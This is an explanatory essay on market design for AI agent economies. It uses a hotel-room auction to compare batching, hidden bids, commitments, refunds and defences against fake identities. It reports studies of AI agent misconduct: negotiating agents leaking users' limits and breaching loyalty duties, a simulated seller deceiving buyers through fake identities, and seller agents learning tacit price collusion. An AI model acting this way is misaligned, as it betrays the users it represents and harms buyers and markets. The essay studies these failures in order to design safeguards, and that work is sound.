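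In a sealed batch auction, each agent submits one bid, the five highest bidders get the rooms, and they all pay the highest losing bid. A winner's own bid never sets the price, so an agent can safely bid its user's limit. The travellers with limits of $180 to $200 win, and each pays $175.

In the third arrangement, the platform sees the bids and is also allowed to trade. It buys the rooms from the hotel at the true auction price of $175 and resells them at $179, telling the travellers that $179 was the highest losing bid. If each traveller learns only their own price, the platform can charge everyone $1 less than they bid.

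| Rule | Rooms' value to winners | Winners pay | Winners gain | Platform gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | $762.50 | $500 | $262.50 | – |
| Sealed batch, honest platform | $950 | $875 | $75 | – |
| Platform trades, one public price | $950 | $895 | $55 | $20 |
| Platform trades, private prices | $950 | $945 | $5 | $70 |

The honest batch ends the race and gives the rooms to the travellers who would pay most, but it also removes most of the discount, because the hotel collects $375 more. To keep the $100 price, the platform could draw five winners at random from the batch, though some rooms would then go to people who value them less.

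Publishing one price for everyone limits a dishonest platform to taking $20 instead of $70, because travellers who compared notes would notice if it charged them different prices.

### Making arrival time irrelevant

To stop sellers profiting from the first-offer bias that Bansal and colleagues found, a platform could hold all offers for a few seconds and then show them to the buyer's agent together, in random order.

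Batching offers works only if the buyer can wait and the agent then compares the offers properly. If the agent always takes the first offer it reads, it would in effect pick one at random. Sellers would no longer gain from speed, but the buyer would choose no better. A single price also requires interchangeable goods, so it could work for five identical rooms but not for five building contractors with different skills.

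Sellers could defeat the rule by making private deals before the batch closes or by entering many offers under different names. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates the second tactic in a market for used goods. One dishonest seller runs several identities, each with its own reputation and writing style, and uses all of them to sell poor goods as better ones.

### Hiding offers until everyone has committed

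Agents that bargain in conversation often reveal their users' limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models on simulated refunds, bills and sales. They disclosed the user's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu used a simple rule-based agent that normally secured 70 percent of the achievable gain. Adding one sentence that stated its limit reduced the gain to zero. The scripted opponent always exploited such a disclosure, which real opponents may not do.

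Telling agents to keep information private is not enough to prevent leaks. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in negotiations between agents, explicit instructions reduced the leak rate by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An agent can also reveal its limit through its offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes an agent with a secret budget of $3,000 that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40 percent of the first, and if later increases shrink at the same rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017. In 3,000 synthetic negotiations, prediction programs estimated the limit closely in 82 to 83 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent for a simple guess. Adding random noise to the offers reduced the programs' rate to between 33 and 40 percent, but it also reduced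 the share of negotiations that succeeded from 97 to 90 percent. The simulated agents followed a fixed formula that ended at their limit, so the limits of real agents may be harder to predict.

A single sealed bid leaves no series of offers to analyse. But it suits only simple purchases, since an agent booking a hotel may need to ask about parking before it bids. The bid must also be hidden from whoever runs the auction. An agent can safely bid its limit on an honest platform, but a dishonest one could use that bid to push the price up to the limit.

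Hidden bids would probably share the weaknesses of encrypted mempools, such as metadata that gives away information and bidders who reveal their offers only when it is profitable. Companies could also pay users to reveal their agents' instructions, as Garimidi and colleagues expect searchers to buy decryption keys.

### Separating the platform from the profit

The third hotel arrangement fails because one company sees the bids, decides the result and trades. Separating these roles would help only if the companies performing them were independent. Otherwise, a booking platform could pass bids to a reseller that it owns or that pays it. Similar ties exist between Ethereum's builders and trading firms.

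Changing the payment rule can reduce the need to trust the platform. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the platform cannot raise the price by misreporting a losing bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) examines such auctions for a market where AI models bid to answer a user's request. In a first-price auction, however, bidders offer less than winning is worth to them, so the best-suited model may lose.

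In theory, this can waste up to 37 percent of the achievable value. But if the second-best bidder's value is always at least a fraction α of the best bidder's average value, the auction achieves at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the maximum, where e is about 2.718. With α at one half, that is 82 percent. Trivedi and colleagues then simulated an auction among 110 models, using recorded answers to more than 30,000 prompts. It achieved 99.2 percent of the maximum, while sending each type of prompt to the model that was best at it on average achieved 89.4 percent. Competition mattered in smaller markets. With one strong general model and three weak specialists, up to 5.1 percent of the value was lost.

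These percentages don't show whether users benefit. The analysis assumes that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so they gain nothing whichever model wins. An auction could be 99 percent efficient while the platform and the winning model kept all the value.

Trivedi and colleagues also find that a platform can safely take part if it announces the value of its own model beforehand and bids exactly that amount. This raises the guaranteed minimum, because rivals have to beat a known offer. The hotel platform instead chooses its price after seeing everyone's bids. First-price auctions don't fully solve the problem either. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), if the seller has private information, no one-shot auction can both maximize revenue and leave the seller without a reason to cheat, but an open auction with rising bids can still do both.

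### Bidding captured value back to users

If the hotel meant its discount for travellers, the platform could split the extra $375 that the batch raised equally among the twenty travellers, giving each $18.75. Their total gain would then be $450, compared with $262.50 under first-come service, and the rooms would still go to the highest bidders.

Such refunds depend on strong competition and on the money reaching users. The company behind a shopping agent could choose the platform that pays the company most, and Ethereum wallet providers already have the same incentive. A dominant bidder could also keep much of the value.

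Equal refunds would attract false identities too. Someone who registered twenty extra agents would collect half of the $375. The random draw has the same weakness. One person with 80 fake agents among 100 would win four of the five rooms on average. The priced batch resists cheating better than these two ways of preserving the discount, because anyone who wins with a fake bid has to pay.

### Cheap false identities

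Creating an identity costs almost nothing on most blockchains. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that fairness guarantees usually apply to each identity, so they can fail when one person controls many. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 AI agents had registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, and proposes payment limits based on trust between agents.

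*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reputation system that uses existing payments. The paper's dataset contains 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total. The paper cites an estimate that manipulating a typical reputation in active marketplaces costs $0.0027.

One recommendation system finds other customers of the sellers a buyer already pays and recommends what those customers buy. Fake customers therefore count only if they spend real money with sellers the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on the ratings shown to 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9 percent under a standard recommendation method. The system can't help a buyer with no payment history, and it assumes the attacker doesn't own any of the buyer's existing sellers.

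Proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human is behind an account, would address the refund problem more directly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring it for some benefits, using methods such as iris scans or vouching by people already verified. Users would then have to trust whoever issues the credentials.

### Secrecy and monitoring

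Hiding bids protects users from each other but makes cheating by the platform harder to see. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, give an example. Two people bid 5 and 10 in a second-price auction, so the winner should pay 5, but the auctioneer invents a bid of 9 and charges the winner 9.

The remedy has two rounds. Each bidder first sends a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the bid without revealing it, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone. The bidders then reveal their bids, and anyone can check them against the commitments. The auctioneer can still commit to fake bids and reveal only the useful ones. To discourage this, anyone who doesn't reveal a bid pays a fine to the winner.

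In the hotel example, the platform might commit to fake bids of $179, $184, $189, $194 and $199. After seeing the real bids, it would reveal the first and conceal the other four, gaining $20. A fine above $5 per concealed bid would make this unprofitable, but an honest agent that lost its connection would also have to pay the fine. Ferreira and Weinberg's proof covers a single item and only some patterns of bidders' values, so it applies to five rooms only by analogy.

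The second round creates a new problem because it publishes every traveller's limit. A hotel could use these limits to set prices the next time the same travellers book. Publishing only the price would protect them better, but no one could detect an invented bid from the price alone. Aldridge cites evidence that publishing prices can work. When a reporting system called TRACE began publishing the prices of US corporate bond trades, trading costs fell for the bonds it covered.

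An independent auditor could inspect the sealed bids instead, but could also leak or sell them. Splitting access among several auditors would carry the same risk of secret collusion as Shutter's committee. Designers can choose whom participants must trust and how much to publish, but none of these arrangements provides both full secrecy and full public checking.

### Shared mistakes and tacit collusion

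If all twenty agents read the same misleading review and bid $20 too much, the batch price rises from $175 to $195. The five winners then pay $975 in total for rooms worth $950 to them. A fixed price of $100 would have protected them from this mistake. Errors that differed from agent to agent would also have protected them, because they would have partly cancelled out.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far such deviations cancel. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each decision that the gap between the price and the asset's true value didn't explain. For N agents, the variance of the average deviation is

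(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In their data, the variance was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below 0.010 however many took part. A large crowd of these models was therefore worth only about two independent ones.

More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Using models from several companies may therefore add less diversity than it seems to. In a simulated market where every trader read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline when language models did all the trading. Batching would not prevent this and might worsen the errors by executing all the mistaken orders at once, though nobody has tested that.

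Repeated batches also let agents learn to hold back from competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) simulated sellers that cared about future profits. Prices rose 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers and 36 percent with three, but only 3 percent with five. Giving two sellers different information reduced the rise to 7 percent, and pairing a language model with a simpler learning program prevented lasting collusion. But Agrawal and colleagues found that groups of sellers running different language models weren't always less prone to collusion than groups running one model.

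Twenty independent bidders should therefore find it hard to collude. But if one company's assistant represented all twenty travellers, the number of bidders would overstate the competition. The agents might learn to keep bids near $100, which would shift the loss from the travellers to the hotel.

The payment rule also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), simple learning programs drifted towards very low bids in repeated first-price auctions, but not in second-price ones. Competition returned when the programs were given the lowest bid that would have won. This supports publishing some information after each batch, though the result may not hold for language models. The low bidding also complicates the case for first-price auctions, which Trivedi and colleagues prefer partly because the alternatives are open to collusion.

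### Proposals for sharing out scarce goods

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss a case much like the hotel example, in which two assistants want the same accommodation. One could give way in return for compensation and use the money for something its user wants more. They also suggest giving every user an equal budget of a virtual currency, so that the travellers' bids would depend less on wealth than bids in dollars do. The aim is for no user to prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The researchers acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid better, and they do not test the idea.

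Other proposals have gone as far as simulations. *Agent Exchange* (2025) outlines a platform that switches between auctions, negotiation and direct assignment, but includes only a preliminary empirical study. *BLAST* (2026) has language-model agents trade radio spectrum. In its more varied simulated market, they completed 84 first-price auction trades, compared with 25 for agents following fixed rules, but the efficiency gains were mixed.

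Aldridge's matching method does not allocate products by price. Each agent reports how much its user cares about a few features, such as price or battery life. The method finds the main way the products differ, scores products and users on that scale, and matches them in order. In 100 simulated markets, 15.6 percent of agents did worse than they could expect from a random assignment, compared with 50.3 percent when products were assigned at random. But a necessary condition for the method's fairness guarantee held in only 22 of the markets, and agents could gain by misreporting. The method would help little with the hotel rooms because it works poorly when everyone wants the same thing.

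Aldridge also proposes a "digital dark pool", a blockchain that hides orders and publishes only the prices of completed trades. She is affiliated with AbleBlox, the company developing it. The main support for the proposal is her own model, in which traders' total benefit was 17 percent higher in a dark pool than on an ordinary exchange. She says it is still unknown how traders would behave on an open network.

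The position paper *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that well-behaved agents are not enough if a market's rules reward speed races or manipulation, and that designers should specify those rules mathematically. It includes no experiments.

### The case for ordinary rules, audits and competition law

Changing the order of trades would prevent few of the losses in the experiments with agents. A simple rule can do more. For example, a one-sentence instruction curbed exaggeration among sellers of data tools.

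Audits could catch other failures. Liu turned legal duties of human agents, such as loyalty and confidentiality, into automatic checks of negotiation records, and found that models breached at least one duty in 48 percent of the agreements they reached. A real auditor would also need to know the user's instructions and limits, so auditing would create another store of sensitive information.

Financial markets already have rules for automated trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated academic designs for language-model traders and found that none included the controls those rules require. Adding these controls seems more urgent than inventing a new kind of auction.

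Competition law could also apply to agents without proof of what a model intended. "On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion" notes that enforcers can't observe executives' intentions either, so they look at conduct instead. But collusion through shared learning biases would remain hard to prosecute.

For everyday purchases, the case for ordinary rules is stronger than the case for special market design. The median x402 payment is one cent and the seller sets the price, so there is no order of trades to exploit and a batch auction would have nothing to clear. Market design matters more when goods are scarce or each order moves the price, because a platform that sees the bids can profit from them without breaking any visible rule. A legal ban on using the bids to trade would need a record of them that the platform couldn't alter afterwards.
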